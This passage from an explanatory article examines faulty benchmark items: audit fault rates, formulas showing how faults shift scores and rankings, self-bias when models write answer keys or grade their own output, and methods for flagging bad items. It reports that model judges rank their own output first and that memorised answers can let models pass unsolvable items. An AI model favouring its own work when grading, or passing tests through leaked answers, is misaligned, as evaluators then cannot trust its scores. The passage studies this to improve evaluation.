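| CreativeBench | Models | Tests for 300 random problems | 10.9% faulty (7.4% to 14.4%) |
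| MIRROR | Models | 420 automatic labels | 0.24% wrong labels, 10% disagreements of any kind |
| GAPS | Models | Generated questions against human-written ones | More than half of the generated questions preferred |
| FrontierMath, at release | People | Errors in questions, keys and graders | 7% faulty (estimate) |
| FrontierMath, June 2026 | People | The whole benchmark, with help from AI | 42% faulty |
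| SWE-bench Verified | People, with screening by developers | 138 difficult tasks | 59.4% faulty |

The last column of the table doesn't show that models write sounder items than people, because the audits differ in at least three ways that affect the result as much as who wrote the items could.

The first is difficulty. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. An author has many more chances to make a mistake in such a problem than in a short programming exercise. If one step in a hundred contains a mistake that nobody catches, about 3% of three-step problems and 39% of fifty-step problems will have a wrong answer, even if the author is equally careful with both.

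The audits also differ in depth. AutoCodeBench's annotators read each problem alongside a model's opinion and gave a yes or no. FrontierMath's second review used models that could solve many of the problems, along with a thorough check by people. The measured fault rate for the same problems rose from 7% to 42%. Because audit depth can matter this much, the table alone can't show whether people or models write fewer faulty items.

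Finally, the teams counted different things. AutoCodeBench didn't count lax tests as faults, and MIRROR's headline figure didn't include misread replies. OpenAI looked for material flaws in difficult tasks, while Epoch AI counted every problem it had to correct or remove because of an error. Epoch AI described these errors as small but critical, so a problem with one wrong sign in the answer key would count the same as a problem that made no sense.

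The papers that introduced the machine-written benchmarks in the table also audited them, while the two worst results for human-written items came later, after stronger models had worked through the problems. The fairest comparison for AutoCodeBench's 12.4% and CreativeBench's 10.9% may therefore be FrontierMath's original 7%. That comparison slightly favours people, but it is weak evidence because the 7% turned out to be far too low. The first figures for AutoCodeBench and CreativeBench could also be too low, and a later audit with better models might show by how much.

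### Is human authorship a good standard?

These audits do show that expert authorship doesn't guarantee a reliable benchmark. FrontierMath had specialist authors and reviewers, and SWE-bench Verified had been screened for the kind of fault that OpenAI later found in it. Auditors have also found faulty items in MMLU and SWE-Bench Pro. A team judging whether its generated items are good enough shouldn't assume that the human-written items it compares them with are free of errors, as Yuan and colleagues in effect did by treating every answer key in MATH as right.

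This doesn't mean a model could have written a better FrontierMath. The problems in AutoCodeBench and CreativeBench are much easier, and BenchMaker's results suggest that a model's answer keys get worse as it tries to write harder items. Stronger generators may be able to write harder items before this happens, but the audits in the table can't show how hard those items can be.

A fault rate also doesn't measure how good the ideas behind the items are. Epoch AI corrected 135 of its 147 faulty problems, so most were worth keeping once fixed. A generated set could have fewer errors and still be less useful, for instance because half its questions test the same thing. A benchmark maker choosing between the two would need to know how much work it would take to repair the faulty problems and to write more varied ones.

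A fair comparison would have people and models write items on the same topics and of the same difficulty. Reviewers would check all the items in random order, without knowing who wrote which, and apply one definition of a fault to the question, the answer key and the grader. GAPS comes closest, but it measured which question clinicians preferred. The reviewers would also need to solve each item themselves, because the history of FrontierMath suggests that even expert vetting can miss most of the errors.

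A study comparing the fault rates of generated and human-written items would have to be fairly large. If 12% of the generated items and 8% of the human-written ones were faulty, researchers would need almost 900 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 300 of each, as many as CreativeBench's experts read, the chance would be only a little more than a third.

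## When do faulty items change the result of an evaluation?

A fault rate of about 12%, like the one the annotators found in AutoCodeBench, can wreck a comparison or barely affect it, depending on which models pass the faulty items. Let e be the fault rate, a a model's accuracy on the sound items and g the share of the faulty items it passes. Out of N items, the model passes (1 − e)N × a sound ones and eN × g faulty ones. Dividing by N gives:

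observed score = (1 − e)a + eg

BenchMaker's developers used the same formula for wrong answer keys, but assumed that all models had the same pass rate. Here the pass rate g covers every kind of fault and can differ between models. It tends to be low when the key is wrong or the tests check for something that isn't in the question, and high when the grader accepts almost any answer.

If a fraction e of the items is faulty, and a model passes a fraction a of the sound items and g of the faulty ones, its observed score differs from a by e(g − a). Faults therefore lower the score when g is below a and raise it when g is above a. With e = 0.12, a model that solves 80% of the sound items scores 70.4% if it passes none of the faulty ones and 82.4% if it passes them all. A model that solves 30% of the sound items gains 8.4 points if lax graders pass it on every faulty one, so lax graders raise the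 scores of weak models most.

If g is 0 for every model, the highest possible score is 1 − e, or 88% in this example. Gaps between models shrink by the same factor, so a lead of 4 points becomes 3.5. The ranking of the models stays the same, but an evaluator needs roughly 30% more items to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of faulty items that don't change how models rank. The team tested 24 models on 750 tasks that require outside software tools, such as databases and web services. Models wrote the tasks from recordings of successful attempts. When the team ran each task's checks on the recording behind it, the recording failed for 104 tasks (14%). Dropping those tasks reportedly raised every model's score by about six points and didn't change the ranking.

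The six points can't apply to the weakest models. A model that scores 7% has solved about 52 of the 750 tasks, and even if it had failed all 104 dropped tasks, its score would rise only to 8%. This matches the formula, in which faulty tasks take few points from a model that solves few tasks. Rankings also held up in FrontierMath after its corrections, and in YourBench's unreviewed version of MMLU.

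### When two models change places

The earlier example of a generator's close relative showed that the ranking of models can change when g differs between them. With e = 0.12, a 4-point lead can disappear. Suppose model A solves 80% of the sound items and none of the faulty ones. Model B solves 76% of the sound items but shares the generator's mistakes and passes half of the faulty ones.

score of A = 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0 = 70.4%

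score of B = 0.88 × 0.76 + 0.12 × 0.50 = 72.9%

B now leads by 2.5 points, although A is 4 points better on every item that measures anything. In general, the weaker model overtakes the stronger one when:

g<sub>B</sub> − g<sub>A</sub> > (a<sub>A</sub> − a<sub>B</sub>) × (1 − e) ÷ e

The table shows the difference in g that would reverse a lead at three fault rates. The third rate is the one Epoch AI found in FrontierMath.

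| Fault rate | To overturn a 1-point lead | To overturn a 4-point lead | Largest lead that faults could overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 points | Impossible | 3.1 points |
| 12% | 7.3 points | 29 points | 13.6 points |
| 42% | 1.4 points | 5.5 points | 72 points |

With 42% of FrontierMath's items faulty, even small differences in g could have reordered closely matched models. The rankings stayed stable, which suggests that the faults affected most models about equally.

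Faulty items matter most when a benchmark is nearly saturated, because the leading models' scores are then only a point or two apart. Faulty items also make up more of a model's failures as it improves. If 12% of items are faulty (e = 0.12) and the model is marked wrong on all of them (g = 0), they make up about a fifth of its failures when it solves half of the sound items and 87% when it solves 98%.

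A fault that affects every model equally can still change a decision based on a fixed score. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model reaches 80% on a test of some dangerous skill, and 12% of the test's items are faulty. If no model can pass the faulty items, a model has to solve 91% of the sound ones to reach 80%. If every model passes the faulty items, solving 77% of the sound ones is enough. The rankings would be the same in both cases, but the safeguards would arrive late in the first and early in the second.

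### Do generators favour themselves and their relatives?

The most likely reason for a large difference in g is that one of the tested models, or a close relative, wrote the items. BenchBench allows a direct test of this because several models both wrote and answered its roughly 15,000 items. In eight of its nine sets, six models wrote items and ten answered them. In the ninth, on computer science in English, eight models wrote items and twelve answered them.

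Zheng, Luo and colleagues found that family effects were measurable but mostly modest. For the computer science set, they report how much better each family did on its own items than on those of other families. A positive gap looks like favouritism, but it could also mean that the family writes easy items. Their figures for how often all the models answered each writer's items correctly allow a rough correction (in percentage points, calculated before rounding):

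| Family | Gap in favour of its own items | How much easier its items were for all models | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

After the correction for item difficulty, every family except Claude is within 1.2 points of zero. Qwen seemed to do badly on its own items only because they were the hardest in the set. Claude still does worse on its own items than their difficulty would predict, but that result is based on only 243 responses. The correction is rough because the difficulty figures include each family's own answers and leave out items that a judging model marked.

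A low fault rate may explain why the gaps are so small. Two people read 146 generated items, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in five (3.4%). If that is close to the true rate, shared mistakes on faulty items could add at most 3.4 points to a family's score on its own items. But the rate is uncertain, since the agreement figures imply that only one of the five was flagged by both readers. Even with small family effects, the generated sets reproduced a reference ranking of the models much more closely in some subjects than in others.

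Yoa and colleagues found no sign of favouritism in ATAD either. Four model families each generated a version of the benchmark, and in no case did a model from the generating family score highest. This is limited evidence against favouritism, because a favoured model can gain several points and still not come first.

### How much comes from wrong keys?

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found a clearer effect. They had seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each generate benchmarks with BenchMaker's method and then take all of them. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy on its own benchmark by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, then subtracted the same ratio for a human-written benchmark. The result, which they call self-bias, averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. With the average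 bias in mathematics, a model that matched the reference average on the human-written benchmark would score about 10% above the reference average on its own.

The study tested three explanations separately. The test for style had each model reword human-written questions. The test for topic kept the model's questions but had o3-mini reword them and write the keys. The test for wrong keys kept the human questions but used the model's own answers as the key. In mathematics, the effects were 0.021 for style, 0.025 for topic and 0.092 for wrong keys. Wrong keys also had by far the largest effect in language understanding. The three effects overlap, since they add up to more than the total, but their order is clear.

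A short proof explains why a model does well against its own keys. Suppose model i gives answer y to a question with probability p<sub>i</sub>(y), and writes the key in the same way. With T models, the average agreement with one's own key exceeds the average agreement with a randomly chosen model's key by:

(1 ÷ 2T²) × Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>y</sub> [p<sub>i</sub>(y) − p<sub>j</sub>(y)]²

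A sum of squares can't be negative, so on average models never score lower with their own answer keys, and they score higher whenever their answers differ. In the earlier question about multiples of 4 or 6, the right answer is 33 and the tempting wrong one is 41. Suppose a strong model answers 33 nine times in ten, a weak one does so three times in ten, and both otherwise answer 41. If each writes its own key, the strong model matches it 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and the weak one 58% (0.3² + 0.7²). The weak model's score is nearly double its true accuracy of 30%, because it often repeats the wrong answer in its key.

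The fault rate in this study was also close to the one in the worked example. By o3-mini's judgement, 87.7% of the generated answer keys were correct, so about 12% were wrong. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions of this difficulty, but the same problem could return on questions hard enough to challenge them.

Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by mixing items from several generators. In their main experiment, the bias in mathematics was initially 0.121. Sharing topics, rewording each other's questions and using other models' answers to help correct the answer keys lowered it only to 0.100. Pooling the resulting benchmarks lowered it to 0.022, and giving more weight to benchmarks that agreed with the rest lowered it to 0.014. The correlation with scores on MATH rose from 0.79 to 0.94.

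Most of that improvement probably comes from dilution. When three generators contribute equally, each model wrote only a third of the items, so its advantage should fall to about a third of its earlier size, or 0.033. A test with three generators found 0.031. Pooling makes g more equal between the models, but it doesn't repair the items. Key correction raised accuracy only from 87.7% to 89.2%, which would barely raise the ceiling on scores.

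If wrong answer keys cause most of the bias, then most of it should disappear when the model that writes the questions doesn't also supply the answers. Chen and Liu (2026) did this in *SemVerBench* for questions about software versions, such as whether version 1.0.5 of a package satisfies the requirement ">1". (In Rust's package manager it doesn't, because ">1" means 2.0.0 or later.) Claude, GPT and Gemini models each proposed 60 items, and another 60 came from official test suites. Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers and kept an item only if two independently written programs gave the same answer.

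No model did significantly better on its own family's items. GPT-4.1 had the largest advantage, scoring 84.4% on its own family's items and 74.4% on items by the other two families, but with so few items the true advantage could be anywhere from about −2 to +22 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly worse on its own family's items, scoring 70.0% against 83.9% on the others. If Gemini's items were the hardest for every model, that would explain both results, because they would lower the GPT and Claude models' scores on other families' items.

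### When the question itself favours its author

A model may write questions that suit it, even if the answer keys are correct. The formula doesn't capture this favouritism, because the items are sound and the advantage is part of a. In DynamicMCPBench, models scored an average of only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by their own family. But GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its family's tasks and 46.4% of the others. Its overall score of 50.3% implies that its family wrote about 15% of the tasks, so the difference added nearly four points to its score. When Kamiński and colleagues removed each model's own-family tasks, GLM-5.1 dropped from second place to third, while the ranking as a whole barely changed. GLM's tasks may just have been easier, but the results show that one model can have a large gap even when the average is near zero.

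Translation gives stronger evidence, because a separate program can score the results. For *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, languages with relatively little training data. All three models translated every text into English. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, each of the three ranked itself first. Claude gave itself an average rank of 1.12, where 1 is best, while the other two ranked it 1.56 and 1.78.

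To separate the effect of grading from that of writing the texts, Xu and colleagues replaced the grading model with an independent scoring program. Claude's advantage over its peers' ranking then fell from 0.55 to 0.09 of a rank, so most of it had come from grading. GPT-4.1's fell only from 0.29 to 0.24, which suggests that the texts accounted for most of its advantage.

The texts were often repetitive. About 22% of Gemini's repeated the same four-word sequences many times, and models performed better on their own repetitive texts than on those of other models. Using only the most varied quarter of the texts reduced the bias for all three models. The bias was also much smaller when the models wrote the texts in English and then translated them into Bemba or Aymara.

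The team reports that bias also nearly disappears for English and Korean prompts in a test of open-ended chat. The results for Gemini and Claude fit this, but GPT-4.1's advantage was about 0.2 of a rank in English, Korean and Bemba. The three models mostly agreed when they ranked clearly weaker open models, since a small advantage doesn't change the ranking when the gap is wide, as in the table of leads above.

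### When the judge decides who wins

A judging model can also change how models rank, even on questions that people wrote and cleaned. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, to make Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician reviewed every problem twice. The team edited 14.6% of the problems and set aside 5.6% that the usual marking couldn't handle, mostly because they required a proof or an estimate or relied on an image.

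Five models then answered the 4,181 remaining problems, and two judging models, GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, compared every answer with the key. Omni-Judge is a small model that Omni-MATH's makers had trained for this purpose.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini | Change on the hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −3.9 points |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | −2.3 points |
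| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | +12.0 points |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | +9.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | +6.7 points |

Changing the judge moved Gemini from 3.6 points behind Kimi to 3.1 points ahead. On the hardest quarter of the problems, the gap between the two models shifted by about 16 points. These problems should best separate strong models, but their answers are also harder to compare. In one case, the answer key gave a sum, which GPT-5 had simplified to a short formula. Omni-Judge marked the formula wrong, but two mathematicians, with help from several models, confirmed that it was equal to the sum.

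Mathematicians also checked 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. Excluding cases where the problem or key was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases. Yet GPT-5's score differed by only one point between the judges, so Omni-Judge must have passed roughly 150 answers that GPT-5 mini failed and failed roughly 190 that GPT-5 mini passed. Two judges can therefore give a model nearly the same score while disagreeing on 8% of its answers. For Gemini, far more of the disagreements went in one direction.

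Using a better judge doesn't fix a faulty item. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including 9 and 2. GPT-5 mini, the judge, had been told to trust the key, so it marked GPT-5's complete answer wrong and would have passed a model that found only the four pairs.

The problems the team set aside show other ways in which g can differ between models. For 28 of the 61 problems with images, GPT-5 replied that it needed the missing picture or other information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. A model that guessed would sometimes have passed, so these items penalise a model for replying that information is missing.

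Another problem is to find the smallest positive whole number that doesn't appear anywhere in the problems of a 2023 mathematics contest. Nobody could work that out without the contest papers, but GPT-5 gave the correct answer, 22. It may have guessed or seen the papers in training. A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers can pass unsolvable items and match wrong answer keys, which would give it a higher g than a more capable model that has never seen the answers.

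## How can reviewers find the faulty items without reading everything?

Experts needed about 24 minutes to check each of the machine-written finance and machine-learning problems described earlier. At that rate, checking 1,000 items once takes 400 hours. If 5% of the items are faulty, reviewers spend 380 of those hours on items with nothing wrong. Having them check the suspicious items first could save most of this time.

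Two numbers describe how well such a method works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty items that the method flags. If a benchmark has 50 faulty items and a method flags 40 items, 30 of them faulty, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Precision is fairly easy to measure because reviewers only have to read the flagged items. Measuring recall requires knowing how many faulty items the method missed, so few studies report it.

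### Items that strong models fail and weak ones pass

People who design exams have long looked for bad questions by checking which students answer them correctly. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, do the same with language models in place of students. One of their three statistics is the item-total correlation, which measures whether the models that pass an item also tend to score well on the whole benchmark. In this made-up example, six models have taken a test of 100 items, and 1 means a pass:

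| Model | Score on the whole test | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Item-total correlation | | 0.88 | −0.68 | undefined |

Item 1 looks sound because the three best models pass it and the others fail. Item 2 could be the earlier question about multiples of 4 or 6, with 41 in the key instead of 33. The best models fail it because they correctly subtract the overlap, while some weak models pass because they don't. Passing item 2 therefore correlates negatively with overall performance, which puts the item near the top of the reviewer's list.

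The reasoning behind the statistic starts from how people use benchmarks. If a model's total score captures everything the benchmark can reveal about its ability, and its results on different items are otherwise independent, the chance of passing an item has to follow this formula:

chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ − z)</sup>)

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the item's difficulty. At any difficulty, a more able model is more likely to pass, so passing an item should correlate positively with total score. A negative correlation suggests that either the item is faulty or the benchmark measures more than one ability. For example, a sound poetry question in a mathematics test could have a negative correlation if the models that are best at mathematics happen to be worse at poetry.

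One flagged item came from AIR-Bench, a safety test. The prompt, written in heavy slang, asks for a comic-book character who is a scheming South Asian "bird" (slang for a woman) and runs a technology company. The item is supposed to test whether a model will produce a negative stereotype, but models that wrote about actual birds did better than models that understood the request.

For their main test, Truong and colleagues used a related statistic, the average correlation between an item and each of the others. Experts then read the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which ranks items with a similar kind of model, reports that precision drops further down the list, partly because many lower-ranked items have no single best answer.

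Precision also means little unless we know how many faulty items a random sample would contain. An earlier review of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K marked 88 of 997 as invalid, or four to five in a random 50. Truong and colleagues also counted faults in the grader. By that definition, about 30 of the first 100 problems were faulty, so a random 50 might contain 15.

The team used those 100 problems to test whether a model could save the experts more time. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, received each question with its answer key and several models' responses. It had to judge whether the item was valid, name the kind of fault and give a short reason for an expert to check. Truong and colleagues report a precision of 98%. That is impossible with 30 faulty items, because even one false flag would reduce precision to 97%. The figure may instead be the share of all 100 problems that o1 judged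 correctly.

Of the 30 faults, 28 were in the grading, such as a program that accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". One of the other two items had a wrong key, and the other was ambiguous. The result is good evidence that a model can notice when a grader rejects a correct response, but almost no evidence that it can find wrong keys.

Response statistics miss some faulty items, as item 3 in the table shows. If the key is so wrong that no model matches it, every model fails and there is no correlation to calculate. There is also no correlation to calculate when a lax grader passes every model. On GSM8K, each of the three statistics placed many faulty items near the top of its list and few further down, and the faulty items they found were partly different.

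The method also needs results from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because closely related models give nearly the same pattern of answers. These results are often already on a leaderboard for a popular public benchmark, but a newly generated benchmark has none, and running 60 agents on long tasks just to find the faults could be very expensive.

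### When every model rejects the key

A cheaper method needs only a few strong models. If they all choose the same answer and it differs from the key, a person checks the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried this on MMLU, whose questions come from human exams and similar sources. Twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, answered 5,406 questions, and on 69 of them all twelve chose the same answer, and it differed from the key (EconoTimes, *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions*, 2026).

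The answer key was wrong in 63 of the 69 cases, and the researchers couldn't settle the other six, so precision was at least 91%. One of the questions with a wrong key was what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what the import subtracts from net exports.

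Recall was much lower. The set included 85 wrong answer keys that experts had corrected in an earlier project, MMLU-Redux, and the twelve models all agreed on a different answer for only 34 of them (40%). One model that gives the keyed answer, or makes some other mistake, is enough to prevent a flag. If each of twelve models independently answers a question correctly 95% of the time, all twelve are right only 54% of the time.

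Reviewers can catch more wrong keys by flagging items when only a majority of models agree on an answer other than the key, but then they have to read many more sound items. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks that flagged a question when at least half of the models chose the same non-key answer. This produced 1,140 flags. A model with access to authoritative sources checked 998 of them and found a wrong key in 23.8%. The questions and models differ from those in the MMLU study, so the looser rule may not explain the whole drop in precision.

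Precision also depends on how hard the questions are for the models. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have wrong keys, and the models all give the right answer to half of those 20. If they also share a wrong answer on 1% of the sound items, reviewers get about ten real faults and ten false alarms. If they share one on 10% of the sound items, there are 98 false alarms and precision falls to 9%. In the MMLU study, at most six of 5,406 questions, about 0.1%, were false alarms, because these questions are easy for current models.

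A unanimous answer can easily be wrong on harder questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared groups of eight candidate answers to medical questions with the answer key. Between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong on three fairly standard question sets, and 79% were wrong on MedXpertQA, a much harder set. Some of these answers were counted as wrong because the key was at fault, but errors in the key are unlikely to explain a rate of 79%.

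The strength and variety of the models matter too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on the more than 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option that the key marked wrong, and six of those questions turned out to be faulty. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) used only three small models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, all the readable answers matched each other but not the key. However, when two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, so the team treats the 134 questions only as candidates for human review.

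Their experience also shows why a flagging program needs testing. An early version sometimes recorded the answer key in place of a model's own answer, which made the model appear to agree with the key. After the team fixed this, the number of items on which every model disagreed with the key rose elevenfold.

### Errors that the models share with the key

No rule based on disagreement can find a wrong key that the models agree with, because they all pass and the item looks easy.

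This problem is probably worse for machine-written items. People wrote most of MMLU's keys, and many of the errors are slips that a language model would not be especially likely to repeat. A key written by a language model is more likely to contain a mistake that other models also make, because models' errors are correlated. Recall on a generated benchmark may therefore be lower than the 40% on MMLU.

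An audit in *From Small to Large* (2026) shows how the flags are distributed. After twelve models answered a collection of medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 of the questions without knowing how any model had answered. It chose its own answer before rating the answer key. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined every flag, and the flag stood only if that reviewer also rejected the key.

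| How the models had done | Questions audited | Flags that stood | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve failed | 107 | 65 | 61% |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| All twelve passed | 60 | 0 | 0% |

A reviewer with little time should begin with the questions that every model fails. But only 22 of the 125 upheld flags were for plainly wrong answer keys. Another 63 were for ambiguous or flawed questions, 37 for a second, equally defensible answer, and three for outdated keys. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and hardly changed the ranking.

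The last row of the table shows no faults in 60 questions, but the fault rate among all the questions that every model passed could still be as high as 6%, and that group may be large. The auditor is also a language model, so it could have made the same mistake as the other twelve models. To find such errors, a person has to read a random sample of the items where every model agrees with the key, preferably checking them against a textbook or another independent source.

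### Agents that inspect the whole task

Reviewers can use patterns in the answers to spot suspicious items, but the patterns don't show what is wrong with them. For software tasks, finding out can mean reading the surrounding code, running the tests and going through several failed attempts. Agents can do much of this work.

In July 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended after finding flaws in SWE-bench Verified. In each of the 731 public tasks, an agent has to add something to existing software and pass hidden tests. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first compared the instructions and tests with models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks. These tasks then went through two separate reviews.

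In one review, several agents with access to the code independently investigated each task, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. They found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). The filter's precision was 70% if the first review is right and 87% if the second is. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it.

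OpenAI found four main kinds of fault: overly strict tests, low-coverage tests (which check too little), underspecified instructions, and misleading instructions. Misleading instructions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The two reviews agreed on the kind of fault in 74% of cases, and differed most over low-coverage tests. The engineers named these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. This may be because, unlike a strict test that fails a good solution, a lax test that passes a bad one gives reviewers no error message to follow. They have to think of a case that the test should have included.

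The benchmark's scores also suggest that many of the faults helped models. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Even if it passed all 69 or so whose main fault was low coverage, it passed at least 36 other broken tasks. It may have guessed the missing requirements from the rest of the code, or seen the published solutions in training.

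The 30% estimate leaves out any faults among the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, since neither review covered them. If one in ten of those is also broken, the share of broken tasks by the engineers' count rises from 34% to 40%. The audit also doesn't show how well agents would have done alone, because a researcher made the final decision in the agent-assisted review.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* presents *BenchGuard*, a tool that inspects agent tasks much more cheaply. For each task, a model receives the instructions, the reference solution, the grader and the description of the computing environment in a single prompt. It infers the expected result from the instructions, checks the other parts against this, and merges any findings that a single repair would fix. In one task, it found an error that several rounds of human review had missed. The instructions specified a list of drugs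 in chemical notation, but the grader looked for the drugs' names.

The best test of how many faults language models can find used 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had independently corrected 24 problems. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of them, and five models together identified 20. The audit took less than 12 minutes and cost under $15. However, the five models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor points. The team needed up to an hour to sort through the 272 that didn't match the experts' corrections, and concluded that five tasks probably had further problems.

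In one of these tasks, the reference solution drops two samples from the data, although the instructions don't mention it. All five models flagged this, but the experts hadn't marked it as a problem. Whoever wrote the solution probably had a good reason to drop the samples and forgot that the agent wouldn't have this information. A model that compares the instructions with the solution is not prone to this oversight.

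Comparing the parts of an item can't reveal a mistake that they all share. In DSEval's problem set on patient data, for example, the instructions, reference code and grader all mistakenly treat duplicating rows before the split as correct. The one correction that none of the five models came close to finding required the reviewer to know how people in the field use the ambiguous term "frequency ratio".

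### Models that rate items

The simplest approach is to ask a model to rate how good each item is and send the lowest-rated ones to a person. This only works if the ratings vary. In *Comparing Human and LLM Evaluations on AI-Generated Critical Thinking Items* (2025), Kim, Khalil and Shin had one expert and four OpenAI models rate 18 machine-written multiple-choice items from 1 to 3. The items, like those in STAIR-AIG, were for pupils in grades 7 and 8.

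The models were lenient, as in that study, and almost never used the lowest rating, which the expert gave to 11% of the items on several criteria. The expert's ratings of overall quality had a standard deviation of 0.65, compared with 0.39 for o3-mini's. o3-mini also rated the answer choices uniformly, so a reviewer couldn't use those ratings to decide which items to check first.

The expert's comments explain some of the difference. In one item, the correct answer appeared word for word in the passage, so pupils could find it without critical thinking. Other items used unnecessarily technical terms or assumed that a concept means the same in every culture. The models tended to reduce such points to whether an item was easy or hard.

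Like STAIR-AIG, the study is limited by its use of a single expert and models that are now old, and findings like this can go out of date quickly. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published claims about language models on newer models. Only three of the ten claims about models as judges, reviewers and raters had persisted or grown stronger. Current models may well be less lenient than those of 2025. But one of the effects that grew stronger was model judges' preference for their own output, which is a good reason not to let a model rate the items it generated.

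### Who should make the decision?

A model can be useful for flagging faulty items long before it is reliable enough to decide what to do with them. A false flag takes some of a reviewer's time, but a wrong decision changes the benchmark for everyone who uses it. The evidence for letting models make those decisions is mixed.

The cybersecurity audit gives the most favourable evidence. GPT-5.4, the model that checked the flags, had to look for support in trusted sources instead of relying on its memory. Two people reviewed 50 of its decisions and confirmed 46 (92%). But at that error rate, about 80 of its 998 decisions would be wrong, which is a large number given that the audit found only about 240 wrong keys. This estimate is rough because the sample was chosen to cover each kind of decision, so its error rate may differ from the overall rate.

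A single model's disagreement with a label is much weaker evidence of an error when there is no source to consult. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) compares human labels with the judgements of a GPT model and a Gemini model on whether summaries contain invented facts. When only the GPT model disagreed with the label, human adjudicators agreed with the model in 8% of cases in one dataset and 30% in the other. Changing the label in all of those cases would therefore have been a mistake more often than not.

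A second model that argues the opposite case may not help much either. In *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate didn't change any of 746 unanimous answers. Counter-evidence with a neutral instruction worked better, but it overturned only 12% of the wrong answers, along with 3.6% of the correct ones.

Reviewers still have to decide what to do with an item once they know its key is wrong. In the MMLU study, the models' shared answer would have been the right replacement for 61 of the 63 wrong keys. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option and the other had a correct option that none of the models chose. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced MMLU-Redux, reports that repairing faulty questions was hard for models of the time, even with labels describing the kind of error.

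People make better use of a model's findings if they form their own opinion first. OpenAI's engineers had to judge each task from the instructions, tests and reference solution before using the automated analysis. AutoCodeBench's annotators could see the model's review from the start.

Deleting every suspicious item would save repair work but also remove some of the best ones. Of the 107 medical questions that all twelve models failed, 42 had answer keys that passed the audit. Deleting all 107 would have removed those 42, which are the kind of question a benchmark needs when it is close to saturation.

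## What changes when the items test behaviour instead of knowledge?

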